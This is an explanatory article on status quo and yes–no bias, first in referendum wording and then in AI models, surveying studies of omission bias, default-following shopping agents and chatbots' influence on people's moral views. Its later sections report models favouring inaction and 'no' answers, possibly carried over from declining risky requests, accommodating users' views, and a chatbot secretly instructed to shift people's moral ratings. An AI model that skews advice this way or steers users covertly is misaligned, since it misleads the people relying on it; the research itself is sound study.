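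A preference for answering "yes" could explain the missing gain. Suppose that mentioning the current law moves s points of the vote towards it, and that the word "yes" adds y points to whichever side it represents. If the law denies the right, "yes" still means granting it, as in the neutral version, so support changes by −s. If the law grants the right, support gains s points, but "yes" now means removing the right. Support loses the y points that "yes" had added and another y points to the other side, so it changes by s − 2y. Setting −s to −8 and s − 2y to −2 gives s = 8 and y = 5.

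Confusion would fit the results equally well. With s at 8 and no preference for "yes", 86 percent of participants should have supported a right that the law already granted. Only 76 percent did, as we would expect if about 14 percent voted against their own intentions, for instance because they took "yes" as a vote for the right. The three versions cannot separate these explanations. The versions of some questions also differed in other ways. On tribal gambling, for example, people voted on allowing high-stakes gambling in one version and on outlawing any form of gambling in another.

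Newer experiments have had mixed results. Robinson and Warshaw (2023), in *AAPOR 2022 Ballot Measure Status Quo Bias Survey Experiments*, compared ordinary survey wording, wording that stressed the status quo, and ballot language on Medicaid, abortion, guns and marijuana. They concluded that status quo bias probably explains part of the gap between opinion polls and ballot results, but the effects did not always go in the predicted direction. Morisi, Colombo and De Angelis (2019), in *Who is afraid of a change?*, reminded a representative sample of voters during a real referendum campaign that the proposed reform would change the status quo. They report that reactions differed by ideology, so an average may hide opposite effects.

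Some of what looks like attachment to existing law may be a reaction to criticism of the proposal. Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz (2021), in *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias*, argue that opposing a measure works better than supporting it because people give more weight to negative information, not because uninformed voters start from "no". *All or Nothing*, which used three real measures from 2022, also found a negativity bias, which was strongest on the most complex and least polarised issue.

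Leaving the current law out of a ballot label can matter too. In 2016 Californians voted on Proposition 58, which repealed key parts of an earlier measure requiring schools to teach mainly in English. In a survey of 1,800 likely voters split into three groups, one group read the official label, which did not mention the repeal, and another read that the measure repealed existing provisions. According to Fox and Hounds Daily's *Politics and the English Language at the Ballot Box*, the results strongly suggested that the official label was misleading voters.

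### When the wording stops mattering

The political scientist Craig Burnett and a colleague tested ballot wording on same-sex marriage and public funding of abortion, two issues on which they expected opinions to be hard to move. "Simple changes to the text had significant impacts," Burnett says in *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast* (Lucas, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal.

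The study, published in 2015, used a 2010 survey of about 6,100 Americans. One measure was California's Proposition 8 of 2008. Its official description first presented it as a limit on marriage, but changed before the vote to present it as the removal of a right, after the state's highest court allowed same-sex couples to marry. The wording had much less effect on participants who also saw which well-known interest groups supported or opposed each measure. A voter who knows that a trusted group opposes a measure has less need to work out its effects from the text.

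Few people work it out by reading the law. In a smaller follow-up in 2012, the researchers put a link to the full text right below the summary, and 6 percent of participants opened it.

In 2010, Fresno County in California used uncorrected wording for two state measures, so its voters read different descriptions from voters elsewhere in the state. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* compares the results. The wording affected the vote on the measure that got little attention but had no reliable effect on Proposition 23, which both sides campaigned on heavily. This is close to an experiment testing two wordings in the same election, though Fresno's voters may differ from other Californians in ways that affect the comparison.

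Experience may not protect voters from framing the way information does. Lucas describes a 2021 study by the political scientist Ted Rossier that found experienced voters as susceptible to framing as inexperienced ones. In one of Rossier's samples, different framing drastically reduced support for one measure, but results from another sample were inconclusive.

### How British officials test a question

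In the United Kingdom, the independent Electoral Commission must advise parliament on the wording of any referendum question. For the vote on independence, the Scottish government proposed "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The polling company Ipsos tested this for the Commission in late 2012 with 203 interviews and ten focus groups. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that people understood the question and could answer as they intended. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought "Do you agree" pushed people towards "yes", though they expected it to sway only the very undecided.

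The Commission recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?", and the Scottish government accepted this wording in January 2013, according to UK Parliament's *Committee welcomes Scottish Government’s change of position on referendum question* (2013). Under the new question, "yes" was still the vote for change.

A 2013 bill for a referendum on the EU would have asked UK voters whether they thought the country "should be a member of the European Union". The Independent's *Not sure whether UK is in the EU?* reported that a few people in the Electoral Commission's tests did not know whether the country was already a member. Someone who thought it was not might have read the question as a proposal to join.

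The Commission therefore wanted the question to make the current position clear. Streeter (2013), the MP who spoke for the Commission in the House of Commons, explained that it offered parliament two versions. One asked whether the country should "remain a member", with "yes" and "no" as answers. The other named both remaining and leaving and used them as the answers. Participants thought the version with both options was the most neutral. Some saw good or bad associations in the word "remain", but the Commission found no evidence that the word changed anyone's vote.

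The government's 2015 bill used the yes/no version of the question on remaining in the European Union. The Electoral Commission tested this version again, with five focus groups and 89 interviews, and consulted likely campaigners. Electoral Commission (2015) reports that people thought the question biased because it mentioned only remaining and because "yes" was the answer for the status quo. The Commission did not think the question significantly leading, but it worried that supporters of leaving might not regard a vote to remain as legitimate. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" to the question and replacing "yes" and "no" with "remain" and "leave". The government agreed.

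Interviews can show how people understand a question, but they involve too few people to show how many votes its wording shifts. Two polling companies had tested that in 2015 by giving similar wordings to different halves of a sample, according to Number Cruncher's *UK EU referendum*. In ICM's poll, "yes" led by 18 points and "remain" by only 10. In the ComRes poll, the lead was 27 points with "yes" as the answer and 18 with "stay in". Both wordings made the status quo clear, so the change mostly tested the pull of "yes" and the effect of naming the alternative. Each 1% of voters who change sides cuts the lead by two points, so these drops correspond to about 4 points of the vote. That is close to the 5 points for "yes" in the American calculation, though the half-samples were small and some people moved to "don't know".

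John Redwood, a Conservative MP, complained in *EU referendum* (Redwood, 2013) that the Commission was inconsistent. The Scottish question did not mention that Scotland was part of the union and gave "yes" to those who wanted to leave, while the EU question mentioned membership and gave "yes" to those who wanted to stay. Using "remain" and "leave" as the options resolved the complaint for the EU vote, since neither side had "yes".

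### "Keep the law" in California

In 23 American states, citizens can force a vote on a law that the legislature has just passed, which is called a veto referendum. In California a "yes" vote used to uphold the law, so people who had signed a petition for the referendum had to vote "no" to repeal the law. In Alaska, Maine and Wyoming "yes" means repeal, according to Ballotpedia's *California enacts changes to veto referendum ballot language* (2023). The League of Women Voters of California said that voters were often unsure whether they were reversing or preserving a law.

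California's *Assembly Bill No. 421* (2023) replaced "Yes" and "No" on state referendum ballots with "Keep the law" and "Overturn the law". The ballot now asks whether California should keep or overturn a law passed in a given year, and describes the law's subject in up to 15 words. This removes any advantage "yes" had and should remove much of the confusion.

But the labels also change the baseline. Under the old rule, voters decided whether a statute should be adopted. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that voters would now be second-guessing the legislature instead of acting in its place. The objection has some merit, because a law is suspended once officials confirm that the petition has enough signatures, and it stays suspended unless voters keep it. Rejecting the law therefore leaves things as they are on polling day. The new wording is clearer about what a vote does, but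 it presents a suspended law as the status quo.

Nobody yet knows how much this matters in practice. According to Ballotpedia, the state's November 2026 ballot had nine citizens' initiatives, five measures from the legislature and no veto referendum.

### Disputes in 2026

Several American disputes in 2026 concerned what a ballot measure should be compared with. Fischer (2026) reports in *Ruling* that an Arizona judge ruled that the secretary of state must describe a measure's effect on "existing law" and was wrong to mention another proposal on the same ballot. In Missouri, courts found the description of an abortion and gender-surgery measure inadequate because it did not tell voters that the measure would repeal an amendment they had approved in 2024, and an appeals court rewrote the description.

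The description of Proposition 39, on voter identification, originally began with the extra checks on voters' identity and citizenship that the measure would add. California's attorney general changed the opening to "Prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification". Voters who read the revision see citizens losing something they can do now, rather than the state adding a check. The measure's supporters called the change misleading, but a judge upheld the new wording in August (Carroll, 2026, *Judge OKs Voter ID Prop 39 ballot language ‘manipulated’ by Dem foe*).

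In Virginia, the legislature asked voters to adopt new congressional districts to "restore fairness in the upcoming elections". The word "restore" makes an earlier, supposedly fairer arrangement the baseline. The measure passed with 51 percent of the vote, but the state's supreme court then struck it down on procedural grounds. In Florida, a judge ordered officials to rewrite the ballot language for a property tax amendment because voters are entitled to a "fair, clear, accurate and non-misleading ballot statement" (Soule, 2026, *Judge orders Florida to rewrite the property tax amendment ballot language*).

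Courts can correct an omission or a false statement in a ballot description, but they cannot order one that has no frame. Researchers quoted by The Journalist's Resource accept that no ballot title "truly has no frame".

### Why past results cannot isolate wording

Leave won the 2016 referendum by 52 to 48 percent, a lead of about 4 points. In 2015 polls, the change of wording had cut the lead for staying by 8 or 9 points. If that effect had lasted until the vote, the old question might have kept the country in the EU. But wording usually matters less in a long, intense campaign like the one before the vote. All voters also saw the same ballot, so the result can't be compared with a vote on the old question. Burnett says we could know how the wording affected the result only with "a simulated Florida where we can run two elections".

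Question 10 in Alberta's referendum on 19 October 2026 offered a choice between remaining a province of Canada and starting the legal process for a binding vote on separation. In May, the Angus Reid Institute had asked Albertans both this question and a simpler one about leaving or staying. MaplePolls' *Alberta independence referendum polls* (2026) gives the results as 60% to 35% for remaining on the official question and 67% to 30% on the simpler one. Wording does not explain the whole gap, because starting a legal process is a smaller step than leaving, and someone might vote for it only to put pressure on Ottawa.

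About 75 percent of Albertans who voted chose to remain in Canada, with 89 percent of votes counted, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Albertans divided on immigration questions after rejecting separation. Live updates* (2026). Some of the other nine questions were much closer. At least six of them began "Do you support the Government of Alberta", which is similar to the opening Scotland had dropped, and the government campaigned for "yes". The comparison isn't evidence about the effect of wording, because the questions were about different things.

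Long voting records also can't isolate the effect of status quo bias. Californians rejected the challenged law in 29 of the 50 veto referendums held from 1912 to 2023. They may have preferred things as they were before the law, disliked the laws themselves or misunderstood what a "no" vote meant. Opponents may also have spent money on petitions only when they expected to win.

### One tax in two wordings

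A measure on California's ballot in November 2026 allows a cleaner comparison, because the present state and the default differ, as they do with the midnight dose. The state has a temporary tax increase on high earners that will expire in 2031 unless somebody extends it. Two invented questions could both describe it truthfully:

- The state now taxes high earners at a higher rate. Should it continue to do so after 2031?
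- Under existing law, the higher tax rate for high earners ends in 2031. Should the state impose it from then on?

A "yes" vote makes the tax on high earners permanent under either framing, so a tendency to vote "yes" helps the same side. The framings differ only in their baseline. If voters start from the present rate, a "no" vote takes $5 billion to $15 billion a year from public services. If they start from the scheduled expiry, a "yes" vote takes that money from high earners, and a "no" vote takes nothing from anyone.

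Suppose 52 percent of voters would want the tax to continue if wording had no effect, and that s = 8 and y = 5, as in the calculation above. Reversing the answers, so that "yes" ends the tax, gives four versions of the question.

| Baseline in the question | "Yes" continues the tax | "Yes" ends the tax |
|---|---|---|
| The present higher rate | 52 + 8 + 5 = 65% for the tax | 52 + 8 − 5 = 55% for the tax |
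| The expiry in 2031 | 52 − 8 + 5 = 49% for the tax | 52 − 8 − 5 = 39% for the tax |

The tax wins under the present-rate baseline and loses under the expiry baseline, whether "yes" is a vote for or against it. The effects would probably be smaller in a real campaign over billions of dollars, because these people saw no advertising or endorsements. Researchers could still measure the two effects separately by giving each of the four versions to a random group. They could then ask each person what their vote would do, to find out how many were confused.

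Requiring officials to compare a measure with existing law would not settle which question to use, because existing law contains both the higher rate and its expiry. The official label (California Secretary of State, 2026) includes both, describing the measure as one that "maintains" revenue by making a temporary increase permanent "instead of letting it expire in 2031".

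## Tests of omission bias and default-following in AI models

Testing four versions of the tax question on voters would take thousands of people, but a researcher can ask one AI model every version, each in a separate conversation with no memory of the others. Psychologists and computer scientists have used this method to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for omission bias, yes–no bias and a tendency to keep whatever a web page has already selected.

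### Chatbots compared with people

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*. In 13 of the dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, a moral rule conflicted with the best overall result. The models were more likely than people to endorse doing nothing, whether or not acting would have broken a rule, so respect for rules can't explain the whole difference.

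The other nine dilemmas, such as whether to save water in a drought, set self-interest against the common good. The models chose the altruistic option more often than people did, but only when it required no change, which may be omission bias in another form. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates a job that helps many people and must decide whether to stay. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

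A second study, with 474 people, found that most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", a bias that people did not show. Suppose your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. If a model answers "no" both when you ask whether to leave the call to help and when you ask whether to stay on it rather than help, it has advised you to stay and to leave.

A third study, with 491 people, found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between "yes" and "no" answers averaged 4.6 percentage points among people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points among the four models.

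To find out where the biases came from, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. One had only learned to predict text, one had further training as a chatbot, and one, called Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from training the model to behave the way the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

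The comparison covers a single family of models, and a version that answered almost at random would also show neither bias. The results suggest that chat training is a source of the biases, but they don't show which part of the training is responsible. Chatbots may learn to decline risky requests and carry the habit over to dilemmas where declining also hurts somebody, but nobody has tested this guess directly.

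### The same dilemma with the default reversed

As with the footbridge case, a single version of a dilemma can't reveal omission bias. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) found that 19 of 22 models tended to keep to moral rules in a set of hard dilemmas, and that newer models from most companies did so more firmly. Some of this rule-following may have been reluctance to act.

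Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, built a test called OMIT from the same collection of 680 dilemmas, which an AI model rewrote as mirrored frames. In one dilemma, you have hit a deer with your car and it lies badly injured on the road. You are with a friend who knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, he waits for your word, and the question is whether you will have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it unless you stop him, and the question is whether you will stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second.

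There are four possible pairs of answers. "No" to both questions counts as omission bias, because the model avoids intervening even though this leads to opposite outcomes for the deer. "Yes" to both counts as action bias. "Yes" to one and "no" to the other is consistent, because the model favours the same outcome each time.

To select only contested dilemmas, Lee and colleagues had a model answer each pair as each of five moral philosophers, including a utilitarian, who counts total well-being, and a Kantian, who asks whether everyone could follow the same rule. They kept the 218 pairs in which one philosopher consistently favoured one outcome and another consistently favoured the opposite. They then tested eight models, and later five more, without assigning them a role. The table shows the share of pairs in each group.

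| Model | Inaction in both versions (%) | Action in both (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55 | 1 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30 | 5 | 66 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27 | 8 | 64 |
| GLM-4.6 (added) | 25 | 2 | 73 |
| DeepSeek Chat (added) | 22 | 2 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (added) | 18 | <1 | 82 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 17 | 1 | 82 |
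| Grok 4.3 (added) | 12 | 15 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| GPT-4o (added) | 6 | 9 | 85 |

The numbers ending in B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training. In all three families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model showed less omission bias. The smallest difference was 27 percent versus 17 percent, and the largest was 49 percent versus 11 percent. The larger models may also have been trained differently, so size may not be the cause.

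Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of omission bias in the main group, 6.3 percent, but it intervened both times in 23 percent of pairs. Ranking the models by omission bias alone would place it above Llama 3.1 70B, which was consistent more often.

These rates come from hard cases chosen to divide philosophers. The eight main models averaged 30 percent on the selected dilemmas but about 12 percent on a random sample of the discarded ones. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so the figures can't show whether models are more biased than people. Cheung and colleagues included GPT-4o among the models that favoured inaction, yet it has the lowest rate in this table. A model's score evidently depends a good deal on the dilemmas and the scoring.

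### The pull of an answer word

Every question in OMIT asks whether you will step in, so "no" always means inaction. A model that leaned towards the word "no" would score as biased towards omission even if it were indifferent between acting and not acting. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models of the previous generation leaned towards "no" whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B options with "yes" and "no" increased answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 percent, depending on the model.

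The four-version design from the tax example would separate omission bias from a tendency to answer "no". A researcher would ask both whether you will stop your friend and whether you will let him go ahead, so that "yes" means inaction in the second question. Lee and colleagues did not include versions like the second, so their results may partly reflect a tendency to answer "no".

The most detailed study of answer words, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026), tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, on 20 dilemmas in 23 settings that differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Across more than 1.35 million questions, Huang asked whether the model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it, and varied whether "yes" or "no" came first.

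With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest apparent bias. On a scale where 0 means no effect and −1 the strongest possible pull towards "no", it scored −0.91 with "yes" printed first. Huang splits this score into −0.70 from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards whichever option came last. These figures imply a score of −0.49 with "no" printed first, because the second pull would then favour "yes".

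GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased on this measure, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, it strongly favoured affirming whatever the question proposed (+0.42). It tended to affirm both that it approved of a course of action and that it opposed it. Correcting for a bias towards "no" would not fix this.

Huang also shows why wording matters most in close cases. The probability that a model chooses a given course is roughly

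p = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here θ is the model's own leaning between the two courses, from −1 to 1, and m is the push from the wording, which is positive when the wording favours the course and negative when it does not. The number s describes how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with no leaning (θ = 0) chooses the course 73 percent of the time under the first wording and 27 percent under the second. A model with a strong leaning (θ = 0.8) chooses it 99 percent of the time under the first and 95 percent under the second. Either a tendency to answer "no" or a reluctance to act could therefore explain the higher rate of omission bias on OMIT's contested dilemmas.

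Arbitrary labels can have similar effects. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined a study that asked models whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. When the choice in that study was between staying on course and swerving, one label always meant staying and the other swerving, so a model that favoured one label would have seemed to have a view about intervening.

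Oh and Demberg balanced the data and tried 16 forms of the question. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", the least affected model, Llama 3.1 70B, changed about 20 percent of its answers. It gave the same answer in all 16 forms for only 13 percent of dilemmas. These models date from 2023 and 2024, but Huang found at least one such effect in all 23 settings of much newer models.

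### Prompts that reduce or worsen the bias

In the baseline version of OMIT, a model had to answer "yes" or "no" without explanation. Lee and colleagues tried four other prompts on the same eight models.

| Prompt | Inaction in both versions (%) | Action in both (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30 | 6 | 64 |
| Think step by step, then answer | 14 | 14 | 72 |
| State a moral principle, then apply it | 21 | 11 | 68 |
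| Answer, argue for the opposite, answer again | 40 | 5 | 54 |
| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 57 | 1 | 42 |

Thinking step by step halved the rate of omission bias, but part of the improvement came from models making the opposite error. The share of pairs with conflicting answers fell only from 36 to 28 percent, and in half of the remaining conflicts the model stepped in both times. The consistency of Llama 3.1 70B, initially the highest of the eight models, fell from 84 to 75 percent.

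The prompt that asked for a principle told the model to set the question aside and state its general moral position in one sentence, without using the words "yes" or "no". It helped most models, and Qwen 3.5 27B reached 89 percent consistency. The average was worse than with step-by-step thinking because omission bias in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 49 to 90 percent. Without that model, both prompts reduced omission bias to about 11 percent.

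Both harmful prompts ask for a tentative answer first. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model under uncertainty tends to start with inaction and then uses its reasoning to defend that answer. This explanation fits the results, though they did not test it by removing the request for a tentative answer.

Imagining the reversed default did worst, which is surprising because it resembles Bostrom and Ord's reversal test. But Bostrom and Ord ask anyone who rejects both changes to explain why, whereas Lee and colleagues told the model to judge the reversed case as a separate question and then answer the original. They never asked it to compare its two answers, so it could say "no" to both without addressing the conflict. A prompt that pointed out the conflict might work better.

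General warnings about bias can also fail. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three older models instructions meant to counter their biases. The instructions greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option on a list but slightly worsened a group of judgment biases that includes status quo bias, anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy.

Many current models can reason before they answer without a special prompt, and the effect of this reasoning varied in Huang's study. Reasoning removed most of Sonnet 4.5's pull towards "no" and lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's tendency to affirm from 0.42 to 0.22. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly removed the effect of which option came last but left the effect of the word. Claude Opus 5 showed only small effects of any kind at its highest setting. Models asked for a little reasoning often did none, and Sonnet 4.6 at the low setting did none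 on 96.5 percent of questions.

### Agents that meet a preselected option

AI agents now shop and fill in forms on websites for their users, so they encounter defaults that designers set for people. Tests of these shopping agents avoid the problem with "yes" and "no" answers, because the agent clicks on a product instead of answering a question.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 agents to a simulated online grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent had to choose between two products in each of six categories, such as milk and pasta, for a meal with the user's friends. For some agents, the shop preselected one product in each category. The researchers varied the preselected product, so agents that ignored the default would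 have chosen it half the time.

On average, agents kept the default 92 percent of the time with reasoning off and 86 percent of the time with high reasoning, but the effect of reasoning varied widely between models. In Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut the figure from 84 to 48 percent, so the default no longer had any visible effect. But reasoning did not make agents harder to steer in general. When the shop marked one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, 96 percent of choices followed the label without reasoning and 98 percent with it.

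In November 2026 the same group tested three "decision models", a new kind of AI that picks from a list of options without writing any text. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) reports 600 runs of each model in an adapted version of the shop. The models chose the product in question 47 to 49 percent of the time without a default, and 97.5 to 99.9 percent of the time when the shop had preselected it. The satisfaction label had less effect, raising the figure to between 75 and 96 percent. Decision models are much faster and cheaper than language models, which makes them attractive for routine clicking.

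Keeping the default was not clearly a mistake in either study. The user had asked for the agent's "preferred product" without saying what mattered, and the shop sold ordinary groceries. An agent might also treat the default as advice, as people do, or take the shortest route through the page. The experiments do not separate these explanations. In both shops, the agent had no chance to ignore the user's stated wishes or harm anyone, so we can't assume that agents would be as passive about a default that cost the user a lot of money. But if they treat a pre-ticked donation or a green tariff as they treated the milk, the designer of the page will in effect choose for the user.

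### Whether a lower score means better judgment

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, object to the assumption that developers should remove cognitive biases from models. They argue that some human shortcuts work well in the right circumstances, and that a model without them is not neutral. Their example is a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one instead. A car biased towards inaction keeps going. That isn't neutral, but neither is correcting the bias, because someone has to decide which outcome is preferable.

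This objection counts against a simple reading of the OMIT scores. A model that always had the deer killed and a model that always let it suffer would both count as perfectly consistent, though at most one of them can be right. Answering "no" to both versions can also be coherent. Someone might refuse to order a killing and also refuse to interfere with a friend who has decided on one, because they think we are more responsible for what we do than for what we let others do. Quinn and Woollard defend a difference of this kind when people's bodies are at stake. Lee and colleagues say that their measure does not imply that acting or not acting is morally better.

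The objection is much weaker against yes–no bias, although Dentella and colleagues extend it to biases found only in AI models. A careful adviser should sometimes prefer inaction, but it is hard to think of a case where an adviser should prefer the word "no", or the option labelled B, regardless of what it stands for. A model that changes its recommendation when only the labels change has given at least one user the wrong advice, even if we can't tell which one.

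### Advice in open conversation

Most of these tests force a model to choose a word or a letter, while people who consult a chatbot usually get several paragraphs. To test how much the format matters, Huang let the models say in their own words what they would do. Two other models then recorded which course of action each reply favoured. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5 percent were classified by both models as committing to one course, and the two never disagreed about which one. The replies also closely matched the original models' numerical ratings of the same courses, with a typical correlation of 0.87.

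The effect of answer words therefore comes largely from forced answers, so we should expect less of it in ordinary conversation. It may not vanish, because users often ask yes-or-no questions, such as "Should I tell her?", and a model that opens its reply with "yes" or "no" may go on to justify that answer.

Huang's result cannot be extended to omission bias because the stories stayed the same throughout, so the study did not compare a dilemma in which the harm happens by default with one in which somebody must act to cause it. Lee and colleagues did make that comparison but required a "yes" or "no" at the end. Their step-by-step prompt is the closest to how a chatbot normally answers, and with it the eight models still gave conflicting answers to 28 percent of the pairs. Most of the models were older and the dilemmas were unusually hard, so the figure may be much lower for a current chatbot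 answering an ordinary question.

Real users also supply details that test dilemmas leave out. When Sauter and Schirmer stated the benefits of breaking a rule, described the victims' suffering or put the user's family in the story, most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Such details could outweigh a mild preference for inaction, or strengthen it if they make acting sound dangerous.

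A direct test would describe the pump to a model twice, once with the midnight increase already programmed and once with the dose set to stay at 10 milligrams. The model would advise the nurse in its own words, and a second model would record the recommended dose. If the recommendation matched the programmed dose both times, the researchers could add the doctor's reasons for the setting to both descriptions. That would show whether the model was avoiding action or treating the programmed dose as medical advice.

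## How an AI adviser's choice of baseline could shift what seems required

Even if the pump test showed that a model recommends whichever dose is already programmed, that would matter to the patient only if nurses follow such advice. Experiments since 2022 suggest that people often follow a chatbot's moral advice, at least when the choice is hypothetical.

### People who ask a chatbot what is right

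Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got answers both for and against (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). They then showed one of these answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who judged either the footbridge case or a milder one in which a switch diverts the trolley. Among people who read ChatGPT's advice to push the man off the footbridge, 63 percent thought pushing him was right, compared with 25 percent of those who read its advice against. When the researchers attributed the same words to a moral adviser, the figures were 72 and 17 percent.

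Afterwards, 80 percent of participants said they would have reached the same judgment without advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. The figures may overstate the effect, because the analysis kept only the 767 people who could say who had advised them and what the advice was, and people who had ignored the advice were less likely to manage this.

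In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel and colleagues (2025) repeated the footbridge part with 1,269 people who passed a similar check. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70 percent endorsed the push after advice in favour and 27 percent after advice against. When the researchers deleted the reasons, the figures were 77 and 23 percent. They suggest that people find dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any advice that gets them out. If so, an adviser can sway someone without a good argument, and a phrase that only hints at a recommendation, such as "unless you have a reason to change", might sometimes be enough.

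Later studies mostly found similar effects. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley case after reading an AI model's counterarguments. In *Robots in the moral loop*, military cadets moved one point on a five-point scale towards advice to minimise deaths, whether a robot or a human gave it. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) had an AI model give 165 people answers that contradicted accepted moral norms. When the model explained its answers, it swayed them about as much as a human majority did. But in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found that advice had little effect on some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

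### Changes that last two weeks

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people in Hong Kong rated the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their rating, and four with a neutral one. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale and was 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, so they probably didn't notice the pressure. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled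 out drift as the explanation.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to omission bias. The researchers built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from consequences. In their second experiment, 274 Americans judged 20 dilemmas, either alone or after discussing each with one of the chatbots. They then rated 11 new policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including mandatory vaccination, limits on gun ownership and legal euthanasia. The rule-based chatbot made people lean more towards moral rules, and this shift lowered their intention to vote for all 11 policies. The other chatbot had no consistent effect on policy views.

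Lyu and colleagues attribute this to omission bias and status quo bias, because supporting a new policy feels like an act and leaving things alone does not. But their experiment can't separate these biases from a dislike of the policies themselves, since all 11 were new and several used compulsion or broke a rule that many people hold. A better test would also include proposals to repeal such policies. Someone who has become attached to the status quo should oppose repealing an existing vaccine mandate, while someone who has come to dislike compulsion should support the repeal.

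In an earlier experiment by Lyu and colleagues with 124 people, the shifts in moral leaning persisted after two weeks, though the shift towards rules had weakened. None of these studies followed people for longer, so nobody knows how consulting one adviser for years would affect a person's moral views.

### A donation that barely moved

These experiments asked people for opinions, but Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked about donations in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. They entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to an anti-malaria charity if they won. Some people first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The average gift was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, but the differences could all be due to chance. People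 nevertheless rated the AI as the more rational, trustworthy and convincing adviser.

The confidence intervals don't rule out an effect, since talking to the AI could have cut gifts by about £10 or raised them by about £1 compared with no advice. The AI also hardly pushed people in one direction. When the researchers asked the model on its own what to do, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 answers. When talking to people, the amounts it named averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers suggested, and it affirmed what the person was doing in 87 percent of conversations. A model's answer in a laboratory test may therefore be a poor guide to its advice. An adviser that accommodates its users may also adopt whatever baseline they start from.

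### Naming the status quo in a chat

No published experiment seems to have kept the facts of a moral choice fixed and varied only which option an AI adviser called "doing nothing". The nearest is in Pilli and Nallur's *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026). A chatbot asked 1,100 people questions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser, presenting one option, the other or neither as the status quo. Among people who had a simple conversation with the chatbot, 51 percent chose to split a road-safety budget 60–40 in favour of cars when that was presented as the current split, compared with 23 percent when no current split was given and 14 percent when it was 50–50.

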